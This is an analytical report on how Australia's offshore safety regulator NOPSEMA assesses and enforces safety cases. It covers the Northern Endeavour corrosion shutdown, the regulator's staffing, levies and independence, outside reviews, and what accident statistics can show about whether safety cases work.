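Since the 2024 regulations, losing a critical control has triggered a revision only if the operator's safety case names that control as critical. If the operator removes a seabed valve that it did not name, it must revise the safety case only if another trigger applies.

If a valve sticks and works again after a repair, the operator would normally have to report the fault but not revise the safety case. Under the Australian Government's regulations, the operator must notify NOPSEMA as soon as practicable, send a written report within three days and explain the root cause within 30 days, unless NOPSEMA agrees to other dates.

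Operators reported 209 failures of critical controls in 2025, about 40 per cent of all dangerous occurrences. There were fewer than half as many safety case revisions of all kinds, so most of these failures cannot have led to a separate revision. That is reasonable if crews repaired the equipment quickly. But the published figures are also consistent with some operators treating a long outage as damage when they should treat it as a loss.

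The figures are also hard to compare over time. Until 12 June 2025 NOPSEMA counted "damage to safety-critical equipment", and it has since relabelled the whole series. The new category depends on each operator's own list of controls, which can include controls that are not equipment. A fall in future years could mean that controls are failing less often or that operators are listing fewer of them.

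### Inspecting the facility against the safety case

NOPSEMA carried out 83 health and safety inspections in 2025, compared with 60 in 2021 and 135 in 2019. One inspection may cover several facilities, and some take place in an operator's onshore offices. Inspectors check a sample of controls. In 2020, NOPSEMA's policy was to carry out at least two safety inspections of a floating production vessel each year, covering a range of major accident controls over five years.

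An accepted safety case makes the inspector's job easier because it contains the operator's own standards. In 2025 NOPSEMA issued a prohibition notice that stopped a drilling operation because the well-control equipment did not meet the standard in the facility's safety case. The inspector did not have to persuade the operator that the standard was sensible, since the operator had chosen it. But being held to their own standards also gives operators a reason to write vague ones, which assessors need to catch before acceptance.

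The other prohibition notice that year required an operator to take degraded equipment out of service. NOPSEMA also issued eight safety improvement notices, on subjects including permits to work, electrical equipment and management of change. It issued five general directions, which are formal orders to a company, and one of them was about maintaining a hull.

Inspectors deal with most of what they find more mildly, by making recommendations, agreeing a completion date with the operator and checking progress at the next inspection. The *Northern Endeavour*, an oil production vessel about 550 kilometres off Darwin, is a good test of this method because inspectors spotted its main problem almost at once.

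### The *Northern Endeavour*

Woodside, a large Australian energy company, had operated the vessel since 1999. By 2015 the fields were producing about 2 per cent of their peak output, and Woodside planned to stop in the second half of 2016. It kept up the maintenance it considered essential but did not want to spend too much on a vessel that was about to leave.

Woodside then sold the vessel and its share of the fields to Northern Oil and Gas Australia (NOGA), a new company with a single director and no offshore experience. NOGA wanted to keep producing for years. It hired an unrelated contractor, Upstream Production Solutions (UPS), as the operator. UPS therefore held the safety case and the legal duty to follow it, while a NOGA subsidiary owned the vessel and controlled the maintenance budget. The official inquiry into the NOGA group's collapse, *Review of the Circumstances that led to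 the Administration* (Walker, 2020), found only one other offshore production facility in Australia with this arrangement.

NOPSEMA rejected UPS's first safety case and accepted a later version on 19 April 2016. In it, UPS committed to maintaining the hull and cargo tanks under the rules of a classification society, a body that surveys ships against technical standards. The safety case also specified engineering standards for the vessel's structures. An associated plan covered corrosion but gave little detail about walkways, supports and similar steelwork.

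UPS took over in September 2016, and NOPSEMA inspected the vessel the following month. The inspectors found extensive corrosion and no report that measured it or assessed the danger. They made 16 recommendations, half of them about corrosion. The most important was that UPS identify the corrosion hazards, rank them and plan the repairs. UPS agreed to finish by March 2017, then got extensions to September and October. It delivered a report in February 2018, but NOPSEMA found the risk ratings confusing and the repair plans unclear. The recommendation was still open in April 2019.

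Some of the engineering assumptions were also out of date. In 2014 Woodside had found cracks in small pipe connections. It braced the riskiest ones and only inspected the rest, because it expected to close the vessel within about two years. In April 2017 inspectors found no sign that anyone had reconsidered this decision, even though the vessel would now stay in service. A revision is meant to correct outdated assumptions like this one, yet it remained after a change of operator and an entirely new safety case.

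UPS and NOPSEMA disagreed about what the safety case required for the cargo tanks. In late 2018 inspectors found some five-yearly tank surveys overdue. UPS persuaded Lloyd's Register, the vessel's classification society, to accept a less thorough, risk-based survey. NOPSEMA's specialists thought the overdue surveys were enough to show that UPS was not maintaining the structure properly, and inspectors issued two improvement notices. UPS asked the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, to review the notices, and later agreed an amended schedule with NOPSEMA. UPS could argue that it was keeping its commitment as long as Lloyd's Register was satisfied. When an operator commits to an outside body's rules, that body can relax the commitment without NOPSEMA's agreement.

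By March 2019, 118 inspection, maintenance and repair tasks on safety-critical equipment had passed their last allowable date. UPS had not assessed the risk of delay for almost 70 per cent of them. The inspectors made 21 new recommendations when 32 earlier ones were already overdue. They also found that NOGA's subsidiary had hired its own welders, and saw no evidence that the welders were working to UPS's standards.

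NOGA wanted one of its own companies to replace UPS, whose contract was due to end in May. That company submitted a safety case in April, but NOPSEMA rejected it as hastily assembled and weak on corrosion. NOPSEMA then in effect ordered NOGA's subsidiary to keep UPS until a new operator had an accepted safety case.

### The shutdown and its cost

On 1 July 2019 a corroded pipe support fell 5.9 metres to the deck, and three days later a corroded bracket came loose. Nobody was injured. NOPSEMA's senior staff had already decided in June to prepare an order to stop production, knowing that it might ruin the owner. On 10 July NOPSEMA issued a prohibition notice that required UPS to remove the oil and gas from the equipment on deck, survey the structures and repair any defect whose risk was not as low as reasonably practicable. On 18 July it issued a direction to NOGA's subsidiary covering the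 maintenance backlog and the pipes for firefighting foam, which had been due for repair in October 2016.

When inspectors returned in September, 40 per cent of the high-risk objects that might fall still needed fixing, and UPS expected the work to take another five or six weeks. On 18 September, NOPSEMA decided to keep both orders in place. Two days later, NOGA's companies entered administration, a form of insolvency, and they went into liquidation in February 2020. UPS, the registered operator, was not one of those companies.

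The government took control of the vessel. Milne (2026), in *Northern Endeavour oil vessel cleanup set to exceed $2b*, calculated from published contracts that the government had spent $1.5 billion on the first of three phases, which was to prepare and disconnect the vessel and tow it to Denmark for recycling. The vessel left the field in September 2025, two years later than planned. The next phase is to seal nine wells. Some people in the industry fear the final bill will exceed $2.5 billion. The work is funded by a levy on offshore oil and gas production, so Woodside and its competitors are paying to clean up after a vessel that Woodside had sold.

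### What failed on the *Northern Endeavour*

The safety case had little detail on structural corrosion, but it did give NOPSEMA standards against which to judge the tanks and the repairs. In a better safety case, Woodside would have described the vessel's actual condition and reconsidered every decision it had made on the assumption that the vessel would soon stop operating.

NOPSEMA's assessment probably deserves more of the blame. The agency had issued two prohibition notices about corrosion on the vessel in 2013, and it knew that Woodside had been preparing to close it. Six months after NOPSEMA accepted the safety case, its inspectors could not find a basic survey of the corrosion. NOPSEMA would have had far more leverage to demand that survey before acceptance, because UPS could not take over without an accepted safety case. In NOPSEMA's defence, assessors generally rely on the operator's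 information, and the first rejection shows that they did not accept the document without scrutiny.

The inspectors found the right problem within weeks, but NOPSEMA took 33 months to force a solution. Walker thought it debatable whether NOPSEMA should have taken formal action over corrosion in 2018, but accepted that it had based its decisions on good information. He also worried that so many recommendations could lead the regulator to take over the operator's job of setting priorities. A company with 53 recommendations to address can show progress on many small matters while the largest remains unresolved.

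The deeper cause was a lack of money. UPS told Walker that it routinely received much less than the necessary work required, while NOGA claimed that UPS overcharged. NOGA's group had not made a net profit in four years, and its liquidators concluded that it had far too little capital. The criteria for accepting a safety case do not cover whether the owner can pay for the promised maintenance. The separate agency that administers petroleum titles could not apply its financial test to NOGA, because NOGA had bought a company that already held part of the title. Walker proposed that title holders be legally required to make sure that any separate operator they appoint can meet its safety obligations, including by giving it enough money.

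The owner's lack of money also made late enforcement more damaging. Stopping production removed the immediate danger but cut off the income meant to pay for repairs. NOGA received a substantial loan in 2017, when the corrosion survey was already overdue. A formal order then might have secured the repairs while the owner could still afford them, or shown much sooner that it could not.

NOPSEMA has since made structural integrity one of its national priorities. In 2025 it carried out 19 structural integrity inspections, aimed at high-risk facilities such as ageing platforms and floating production vessels. Three of the inspections led to enforcement. In its inspections and investigations, NOPSEMA still finds companies responding late to defects they already know about.

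## The regulator's remit, staff and funding

In June 2025 NOPSEMA had the equivalent of about 171 full-time staff. It pays for them mainly through compulsory levies on the companies it regulates. Some of its senior staff used to work for those companies, so NOPSEMA has to stay independent of an industry that supplies much of its money and expertise.

### Is NOPSEMA a single-purpose regulator?

"Single-purpose regulator" can mean a regulator that oversees one industry, pursues one objective, or has no duty to promote the industry it oversees. NOPSEMA clearly meets only the last description.

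NOPSEMA used to oversee only offshore petroleum and greenhouse gas storage. Under a 2021 law, it also acts as the Offshore Infrastructure Regulator, which oversees safety, structures and environmental protection for offshore renewable energy. This role is still small. NOPSEMA approved the first plan for feasibility studies in February 2025, and the role accounted for $3.8 million of its $53.0 million spending in 2024–25, according to its *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report*.

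NOPSEMA protects both workers and the environment, and these aims can conflict. For example, removing an old pipeline clears the seabed but exposes a crew to heavy lifting. The criteria for accepting a safety case are narrower and concern the safety of people at the facility. In January 2024 NOPSEMA merged its safety and environment staff into joint teams, so its daily work now separates the two subjects less than the law does.

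The law requires NOPSEMA to promote workers' health and safety but gives it no duty to promote the oil and gas industry. Ministers grant the titles that allow companies to explore and produce, and a separate agency, the National Offshore Petroleum Titles Administrator (NOPTA), administers them. NOPSEMA has some indirect influence over titles because NOPTA asks it for advice on companies' compliance in cases such as transfers and renewals, and did so 53 times in 2024–25.

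The government can still ask NOPSEMA to consider economic growth. In July 2025 the Treasurer and the finance minister asked it for reforms that would raise productivity. In its reply, *Summary of opportunities to improve productivity through actions and regulatory reform*, NOPSEMA argued that simpler environmental approvals could encourage investment, but it did not propose weaker criteria for safety cases.

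### Staff and pay

NOPSEMA grew from about 159 full-time equivalent staff in June 2024 to 171 a year later, and had 202 approved positions. Its *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2024) budgeted for 60.7 staff working directly on safety in 2024–25, 47.4 on the environment and 20.1 on wells, plus about 54 support staff in areas such as law, finance and communications. The safety figure includes inspection and investigation as well as assessment.

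In 2009 Bills and Agostini wanted about 75 staff for NOPSEMA's predecessor, which regulated only safety. If NOPSEMA's support staff are divided in proportion to direct staff, its safety work now has a budget for about 86 people.

NOPSEMA pays well above normal public service rates for technical skills. The largest group in its published staff table is 63 regulatory specialists, who earn between $229,945 and $258,687. Other staff at the same public service level earn between $155,411 and $192,713. Twelve well specialists, also at that level, earn at least $316,173, the top of the pay range for most directors. NOPSEMA probably has to pay this much because oil companies want the same people. The chief executive's total package was $525,360.

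The staff table does not show where assessors worked before, but the executives' profiles give their backgrounds. The deputy chief executive in charge of assessments and inspections spent more than 20 years at Shell before joining in 2023. The other deputy held senior roles at BHP, Woodside and a Shell company before joining in 2011. The chief executive, Sue McCarrey, came from government and previously ran the national rail safety regulator.

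### How the safety case levy works

An operator pays the levy every year that its safety case is in force. The *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Regulatory Levies) Regulations 2022* give each type of facility a rating that reflects its complexity. A small platform without living quarters has a rating of 1, a drilling rig 6 and a floating gas plant 25. The operator pays $52,650 for each rating point, plus a fixed $255,700 for its safety management system ($169,950 if all its facilities are mobile). Pipelines have separate, lower rates.

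The crewed compressor platform from the earlier examples would have a rating of 5 if it is not drilling. Its operator would pay:

5 × $52,650 + $255,700 = $518,950 a year

If the operator added a second platform of the same type, it would pay another $263,250 but not a second fixed amount, because under NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Levies Policy* (2025) each operator pays only one fixed amount for all its facilities other than pipelines. The operator also pays for any investigation of an accident at its facility once NOPSEMA's costs exceed $30,000, so a long investigation does not use up the agency's budget.

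All the levy rates rose by 13 per cent on 1 July 2024. NOPSEMA attributed the increase to inflation and public service pay rises. Rates had already risen by 10 per cent three times since 2019, so the total rise was about 50 per cent. Only one organisation responded when NOPSEMA consulted the industry. It would accept only an increase in line with public service wages, which NOPSEMA put at about 9.5 per cent, and complained that the agency had not measured its own efficiency.

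### Where the money goes

The levies were not expected to match the cost of each type of work. These are the budget figures for 2024–25, leaving out renewables:

| Work | Budgeted cost | Expected levies and fees | Share of cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | $26.0 million | $23.3 million | 89% |
| Wells | $9.7 million | $7.2 million | 74% |
| Environment | $19.3 million | $27.7 million | 144% |

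Environmental levies were therefore expected to help pay for safety work, although they are the least predictable source of income. Companies pay part of the environmental levy when they submit a plan, and submissions fell after the Federal Court ruling on consultation created uncertainty about environment plans. NOPSEMA's total levy revenue was $43.7 million in 2023–24, and in its published budget for 2024–25 it assumed only $37.0 million. The regulator spent cautiously and delayed recruitment, so the dispute about environmental consultation could have left fewer people to assess safety cases.

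Levies brought in $61.9 million in 2024–25, including $3.9 million from renewables. Delayed environment plans were progressing again, safety work had increased and the higher levy rates had taken effect. The government also contributed $21.3 million, including a $20 million grant to cover expected shortfalls. With interest and other income, total revenue was $86.9 million, which left a surplus of $33.9 million. Without the unspent grant, the surplus would have been $13.9 million. NOPSEMA estimates a deficit of $0.7 million for 2025–26.

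### What it costs to assess one safety case

NOPSEMA gave operators notice on 112 safety cases in 2024–25, 99 per cent of them on time. Dividing the whole safety budget by that number gives about 0.54 staff-years and $232,000 per safety case.

That figure is far too high as an estimate for assessment alone, because the same budget also paid for 80 safety inspections, the handling of nearly 600 incident reports and complaints, and the review of 94 proposed scopes of validation. NOPSEMA's total spending was also about a tenth below the budget used to calculate these figures.

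If assessing safety cases took between a quarter and a half of the safety budget, each case would cost an average of $58,000 to $116,000. The direct work on each would take roughly 30 to 60 working days, assuming 220 working days in a year. These fractions are guesses, but the range seems plausible given NOPSEMA's other charges. It charges $52,650 to assess a plan for managing wells, and about $146,000 to assess an environment plan for a single drilling activity under one title.

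Only 14 of the 112 safety cases were new. A revision that changes one piece of equipment would normally take much less work than a first safety case for a floating gas plant, so the average is a poor guide to the hardest cases.

### Independence from ministers

The law gives all of NOPSEMA's powers to its chief executive. The resources minister can issue written "policy principles" on how the agency should work, but these cannot cover its regulatory decisions. For example, the minister could tell NOPSEMA to consult workers more often, but not to accept Shell's safety case.

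The minister also issues a Statement of Expectations, which explains the government's policies and how it expects the agency to operate. NOPSEMA replies with a Statement of Intent. A new statement followed the 2022 one in November 2025. These statements can influence NOPSEMA's priorities, and the agency lists reducing unnecessary burdens on industry among its key activities. But a minister's expectations cannot add or remove a criterion for accepting a safety case.

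The minister has more direct influence over NOPSEMA's funding. NOPSEMA proposes its levy rates, the Department of Finance assesses the risks, and the minister approves the rates (Australian Government 2022). A minister who disliked NOPSEMA's decisions could not overturn them but could refuse to approve a levy increase. The chief executive also needs the minister's approval to delegate powers to senior staff.

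An advisory board advises the chief executive on policy and strategy. She must consider its advice but need not follow it, and the board has no say in individual decisions. The board reports to the minister after each meeting, which gives the minister a source of information besides the agency's management. But the board had no chair from January to September 2024. It then had an acting chair for three months, and by mid-2025 it had three members and again no chair.

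In its 2025 productivity proposals, NOPSEMA suggested that the government reconsider whether the board is needed. It suggested the same for the independent reviews that the law requires every five years, even though these had judged NOPSEMA effective. It argued that parliamentary hearings, audits and court cases already provide enough scrutiny. NOPSEMA does face a lot of scrutiny, but a senator or financial auditor is unlikely to notice that an assessor has accepted a weak argument about gas leaks. Since safety cases are confidential, removing the specialist reviews would leave few outsiders able to judge the quality of NOPSEMA's assessments.

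### Could the industry capture its regulator?

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the interests of the industry it oversees at the expense of the public. NOPSEMA could be at risk because the companies it regulates fund it and some of its senior staff used to work for them.

The levies give an operator little leverage over NOPSEMA, because it cannot withhold payment or move to a more lenient regulator. It can, however, choose its own validator. No single facility provides much of the levy income. The operator of a floating gas plant such as Shell's Prelude would pay about $1.6 million a year under the formula, or 2.5 per cent of NOPSEMA's levy revenue.

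However, the safety case levy starts only when NOPSEMA accepts a safety case, so rejecting one for a new facility delays some income, and assessing it again takes staff time. The levy for the compressor platform is less than 1 per cent of NOPSEMA's total, which is probably too little to affect a decision. Most safety cases are revisions, and the operator usually pays the same levy whether or not NOPSEMA accepts them.

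NOPSEMA's dependence on the industry as a whole is more worrying. About 86 per cent of its costs are fixed, so it gets into financial trouble when companies submit fewer plans or close facilities. It therefore has a financial interest in the industry staying busy, although it has no legal duty to promote offshore energy. The $20 million grant reduced that pressure. NOPSEMA has also suggested charging companies according to the titles they hold, which would make its income less sensitive to sudden changes in activity.

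Hiring from the industry brings in the practical knowledge that Montara's regulator lacked. An engineer who has maintained gas compressors is much more likely to notice an unrealistic leak estimate. But the same engineer may assume that the industry's usual practice is the best that anyone can reasonably do. That assumption matters a great deal when assessors apply the ALARP test.

All staff must declare conflicts of interest before they start work at NOPSEMA. Senior managers must also declare their own and their family's financial interests every year. These rules can keep a former Shell manager away from a decision that would affect shares in Shell. They do much less about habits of thought formed in the industry, or about assessors who hope to return to it, though high pay probably helps with the second problem.

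NOPSEMA's record gives some evidence against regulatory capture, since it regularly refuses safety cases and shut down the *Northern Endeavour*. But that shutdown came late, and NOPSEMA still relies mostly on mild measures. In 2024–25 it made 567 recommendations from 146 inspections and took only 22 enforcement actions of all kinds.

Figures like these might come from a captured regulator or from an independent one that prefers to get problems fixed without a legal dispute. The *Northern Endeavour* case is hard to explain if NOPSEMA simply protects companies. The regulator's delay there looks more like excessive patience than favouritism, though the corroded steel was equally dangerous to the crew whatever the reason.

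### One regulator for all offshore energy

NOPSEMA's 2025 proposals would give it a much wider remit, as a single national regulator handling safety, structural and environmental approvals for oil and gas, carbon storage and renewables in Commonwealth waters. One version would also give it NOPTA's work on titles, and the other would leave NOPTA separate.

The main argument for combining approvals is that they now overlap. To decommission an old platform, a company may need both an environment plan accepted by NOPSEMA and a sea dumping permit from the environment department. NOPSEMA already gives the department technical advice on those permits. A single decision would save time, and levies could replace some public spending.

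The Productivity Commission's 2009 review raised the idea of a single regulator, but the government created NOPSEMA and NOPTA as separate bodies, according to NOPTA's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2026). An independent review in 2020 asked the government to reconsider the idea. In 2024 NOPSEMA was still waiting for the government's response.

NOPSEMA would gain staff, income and influence from the change, so its support is weak evidence that the change is a good idea. The version that leaves titles with NOPTA would make NOPSEMA even less of a single-industry regulator, but would keep safety decisions separate from decisions about who may extract oil and gas. This version would also remove the environment department's separate decision, which can duplicate NOPSEMA's work but can also catch its mistakes.

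Adding titles to the regulator's remit would be riskier, because it would bring back the conflict of roles that Cullen, and later Bills and Agostini, warned against. Even if ministers still made the final decisions on titles, the agency that judges whether a platform is safe would also help manage the resource beneath it.

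## What reviews and the accident record show

Outside reviewers have examined NOPSEMA several times and generally found that it follows its own procedures. It is harder to show that NOPSEMA makes operators behave better, and harder still to show that it prevents accidents. The reviewers mostly studied files and asked people for their opinions. The disasters that safety cases are meant to prevent are so rare that Australia could go decades without one even if safety cases had no effect.

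### Does NOPSEMA follow its process?

The most detailed review of NOPSEMA's files was the Australian National Audit Office's 2014 audit. The auditors examined 334 regulatory actions, consulted operators and observed NOPSEMA's staff at work. The actions included 33 safety cases from NOPSEMA's first 15 months, of which NOPSEMA had accepted 24, or 73 per cent. That is lower than the recent rate, but the sample is too small to establish a trend.

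| Safety cases in the audit sample | New | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 9 | 24 |
| NOPSEMA asked for more information or a new version | 5 | 17 |
| Average days with NOPSEMA | 60.1 | 36.6 |
| Average days from submission to final decision | 75.8 | 49.5 |
| Took longer than the legal time limit | 1 | 14 |

More than half of the revised safety cases took longer than the 30-day limit. These overruns were not necessarily unlawful, since NOPSEMA may have announced delays. NOPSEMA accounted for most of the wait. Operators' replies took up about a fifth of the total time for new safety cases and a quarter for revised ones.

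The auditors also checked whether the assessors had recorded each step. In 30 of the 33 files, the assessors had described and justified the scope of their assessment. All 33 files contained both findings on each applicable regulation and a senior manager's review of the lead assessor's conclusions.

This is good evidence of orderly administration, but the auditors did not redo the engineering analysis. They acknowledged that outcomes are hard to compare because each safety case is specific to its facility. An assessor could have wrongly accepted an operator's estimate of gas leaks and still kept perfect records. NOPSEMA complained that the auditors had no background in the petroleum industry. That would matter if they had judged the safety cases, but it is a weak objection to a check of records and dates.

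The audit made three recommendations, none of them about how NOPSEMA assesses safety cases. One concerned governance, including how NOPSEMA measured its own performance, and the other two concerned inspections. NOPSEMA was inspecting every normally crewed facility twice a year regardless of its safety record, and the auditors wanted it to concentrate on the riskiest facilities. They also thought NOPSEMA made too many recommendations after inspections (1,537 from 128 inspections in 2013) and should limit them to matters of compliance.

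The auditors also advised NOPSEMA to consider enforcement when an operator did not act on such a recommendation by the agreed date. Two years later, NOPSEMA's inspectors found the corrosion on the *Northern Endeavour*. Despite this advice, NOPSEMA let the deadlines slip until 2019.

The law also requires periodic reviews of whether NOPSEMA is improving safety. Noetic Solutions' *2015 Operational Review of the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management* (2015) found NOPSEMA "largely effective" on health and safety, including the prevention of major accidents. The three-member panel that wrote it drew on interviews and written submissions, and included David Agostini, who had co-written the 2009 inquiry into offshore regulation. Most of the report covers NOPSEMA's difficult first years as an environmental regulator, so the finding on safety rests on a smaller part of the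 panel's work.

The panel made 16 recommendations, and the government accepted 15. The panel recommended writing regulations for a design notification scheme, and those rules came into force almost ten years later, with the other changes in NOPSEMA's *Safety and Other Measures* (2025). It also recommended giving workers and their safety representatives more ways to deal with NOPSEMA.

The government's safety review, which produced the design scheme, dealt with the rules more than with NOPSEMA's performance. The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources set out its proposals in a draft policy framework, *Offshore Oil and Gas Safety Review*. Before remaking the regulations in 2024, the department also checked whether the 2009 version still worked. The Australian Government reported that the 2009 regulations, with the safety review's changes added, were fit for purpose. The department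 reached that conclusion in consultation with NOPSEMA and the titles administrator, so the check was not independent.

### Do operators behave better because of it?

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *2020 Statutory Review of the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management* (2020), which mainly covers 2015 to 2019, came closer to addressing this question. For the review, the consulting firm Deloitte read NOPSEMA's procedures, interviewed staff and outsiders, sat in on a Compliance Committee meeting, and ran a survey and an industry workshop.

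Deloitte considered NOPSEMA's assessment procedures robust, but it doubted that anyone was getting full value from the safety cases. Some companies described them as a box-ticking exercise. Head-office teams wrote them and handed them to the people running the facility only after NOPSEMA had accepted them. Some were too long for workers to use. Companies also complained that NOPSEMA asked for information already in the submission, and that the growing effort did not change the controls on the facility.

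That last complaint is the most serious. If a safety case stays in head office, it cannot affect how a technician tests a valve.

NOPSEMA's assessors also complained that some operators submitted weak documents, waited for NOPSEMA to list the faults, and then fixed only those. They said others put in every possible detail in the hope of getting the document accepted.

Both sides may be right. An operator that cares mainly about acceptance has good reason to pad its safety case and let NOPSEMA's assessors find the gaps. It then learns what the assessors want to read but may learn little about its own platform.

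It is hard to tell how common this is. The complaints came largely from companies that would like less regulation, and many of the complaints also covered plans for wells and the environment. About 44 per cent of those surveyed wrongly believed that NOPSEMA develops government policy. The survey's percentages are consistent with a sample of 57 people.

Deloitte made 31 recommendations. The most relevant was that NOPSEMA consider forming a working group with industry to clarify what a safety case must contain and how the two sides should deal with each other during an assessment. Deloitte suggested the group look at talks before submission and clearer criteria for assessors' decisions. Deloitte also wanted the government to consider making company officers personally liable if they fail to exercise due diligence over safety. Officers who could be prosecuted would have more reason to find out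 whether the crew was following the safety case.

Deloitte concluded that NOPSEMA was making a positive contribution, but warned that a regulator's precise contribution is hard to measure because operators control the hazards directly, and equipment, oil prices and company policies all change at the same time. NOPSEMA also had no clear definition of success.

Earlier reviewers had raised much the same problem. In 2014 the auditors found that NOPSEMA's performance measures mostly counted activities. In 2015 the Noetic panel asked NOPSEMA to publish trends in process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions). It also suggested using lead indicators, which are signs of trouble that appear before an accident, such as a growing number of overdue valve tests. Deloitte found in 2020 that NOPSEMA still had only limited access to such data from companies, although this data would best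 show whether operators were improving.

A more recent survey is favourable but adds little on this point. According to NOPSEMA (2025), it hired a consultancy that invited 90 organisations to the survey. Fifty people registered and 34 finished it. If those 34 all came from different organisations, the response rate was 38 per cent.

More than half of the 34 online respondents rated NOPSEMA effective or very effective, and about 70 per cent called its enforcement professional and fair. The respondents were not a random sample, and the groups taking part included NOPSEMA's own advisory board. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure for enforcement could have been anywhere from roughly 54 to 83 per cent.

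Average ratings of NOPSEMA's performance rose from about 5.3 out of 10 to between 6.3 and 6.6 over two years. But respondents gave the earlier score from memory, so the rise may partly reflect their opinion of the new chief executive. Some also complained that staff interpreted the rules inconsistently and that expectations about ALARP kept changing. Companies had made similar complaints to Deloitte five years earlier, which makes the complaints more credible than either survey would alone.

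The next statutory review should cover 2020 to 2024. That period includes the power failure on Shell's Prelude and the broken crane wire on the *Pride*, so the reviewers would have harder cases to examine than Deloitte did. The review's progress is unclear.

### Deaths and injuries

NOPSEMA's data tables record one death from 2017 to March 2026, that of a worker on Woodside's North Rankin complex in June 2023. The worst accident under NOPSEMA's oversight happened in the agency's first year, on 27 August 2012, when two workers died on the *Stena Clyde*, a drilling rig in the Otway Basin off Victoria.

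NOPSEMA (2026) reported no deaths in 2025 and injury rates close to their lowest in five years. Its stated aim is to keep Australia's rates of death, major injury and lost-time injury (one that keeps someone off work) at or below international benchmarks. The natural benchmark is the average for the other members of the International Regulators' Forum, a group of offshore safety regulators.

Such comparisons have several weaknesses. A company can avoid recording a lost-time injury by giving a worker with a broken finger a desk job for a week, and this may be more common in some countries than others. The mix of work also affects the comparison, because a year of heavy construction exposes more people to swinging loads than a year of steady production.

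Annual death rates are especially unstable in a small industry, so the yearly comparison mostly shows whether anyone died. With 14.6 million hours worked in 2025, one death would have raised Australia's rate from zero to 6.8 per 100 million hours.

Even a reliable injury rate would be a poor guide to the risk of major accidents. When Deepwater Horizon exploded, company executives were aboard partly to mark the rig's seven years without a lost-time injury.

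### What a record without disasters can prove

If every crewed facility has the same small chance, *r*, of a disaster each year, and one disaster does not affect the chance of another, the chance of no disasters in *n* facility-years is about e^(−*rn*). A facility-year is one facility operating for one year.

Statisticians commonly take the highest rate consistent with a clean record to be the value of *r* at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3.0, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*.

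NOPSEMA counted 56 crewed platforms, floating production facilities, drilling units and other vessels in 2025. The table assumes the number was the same every year and leaves out pipelines and platforms that normally have no crew. Including all 169 facilities would reduce the rate per facility to about a third, but the lower rate would not mean that anyone was safer.

| Record | Facility-years | Highest rate for one facility | Highest rate for all 56 |
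|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2025: no accident that killed two or more people | 504 | One in 168 years | One every 3 years |
| 2012–2025: no accident that killed three or more | 784 | One in 261 years | One every 4.7 years |
| 2012–2025: one accident that killed two or more (*Stena Clyde*) | 784 | One in 165 years | One every 3 years |

The last row uses 4.74 instead of 3 because one event has happened. The result therefore depends on whether the *Stena Clyde* accident counts as a disaster. It killed more than one person but was far less severe than Piper Alpha.

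These are upper bounds, and the true rates are probably much lower. Still, nine years without an accident that killed two or more people cannot rule out an underlying rate of one every three years. That last figure does not depend on the number of facilities, because the bound for the whole industry is three divided by the number of years.

It is even harder to show that safety cases made the difference. Suppose they halved the rate of disasters at a crewed facility, from one in 1,000 years to one in 2,000. Australia would then have a 78 per cent chance of nine years without a disaster, compared with 60 per cent if it had no safety cases, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that they worked. It would take about 54 years without a disaster just to show that the rate was below one in 1,000.

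Data from other countries would add facility-years, but would also mix different seas, equipment and laws. Counting the failures that come before a disaster is a better approach. Operators reported 209 failures of critical controls in 2025. If those failures were independent of one another, a fall to about 165 the next year would be too large to attribute to chance, so NOPSEMA could detect a change of about a fifth within a year.

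Fewer reports would not by themselves show that there were fewer failures, because an operator that tests its valves less often will find fewer faults even if its list of critical controls stays the same. The number of failures found per 1,000 tests, for a fixed list of equipment, would be much more informative.

### Hopkins and Leveson on whether safety cases work

Since the accident record cannot settle the matter, experts have argued over how safety cases should affect people's behaviour. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist known for his studies of industrial disasters, defended the approach in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012). He argued that the document is only one part of the system. In his view, the operator also needs a method for managing hazards and a general legal duty to keep people safe, workers must take part, and the operator must make its case to a competent, independent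 regulator.

Hopkins argues that the regulator stops the safety case from becoming a paper exercise. Its staff need enough expertise to challenge the operator's engineers, and they must visit the facility to check that the operator is doing what it promised. On this view, Australia was right to replace its weak state regulators with a specialist body, and Montara shows why someone with enough expertise must examine a plan.

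This argument is persuasive, but it makes it hard to test whether safety cases work. If a facility with an accepted safety case explodes, a defender of safety cases can always say that the regulator was not competent enough. A proper test would have to define competence in advance, for example by the number and experience of the assessors, and then compare the results of strong and weak regulators.

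Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is much more sceptical. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she pointed out that there was little careful evidence that safety cases work, despite all the advice on how to write them. She also argued that the task encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is, but would look for different evidence and interpret it differently if asked to show how the system could kill someone.

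On the compressor platform, for example, an engineer who wants to justify an estimate of one serious leak every 100 years might cite the good record of similar compressors and explain away two early seal failures as faulty installation. Each step could be reasonable and the engineer could be honest. A colleague asked to find the most likely way for the compressor to leak would start with those two seals.

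The best-known example of this failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case should have revealed the danger. The people who wrote it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases".

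The Nimrod safety case supports Leveson's account of how people write these documents. It is weaker evidence against a system like Australia's, because the Ministry of Defence both operated the aircraft and approved the safety case. Hopkins could reasonably answer that the regulator he considers essential was missing.

Australian law also protects somewhat against confirmation bias. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident before it argues that the risk is low enough. Workers have to take part, and they may know about the seals. NOPSEMA's assessors have no stake in the operator's argument, and they turn down about one safety case in six.

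That protection is incomplete because the same company identifies the hazards and argues that it has controlled them. Assessors generally trust its facts and examine only some topics in detail, so they can miss a danger that the operator has explained away. An operator could meet Leveson's objection more directly by having a separate team argue against the safety case and including the team's findings in the document. The regulations do not require this but seem to allow it.

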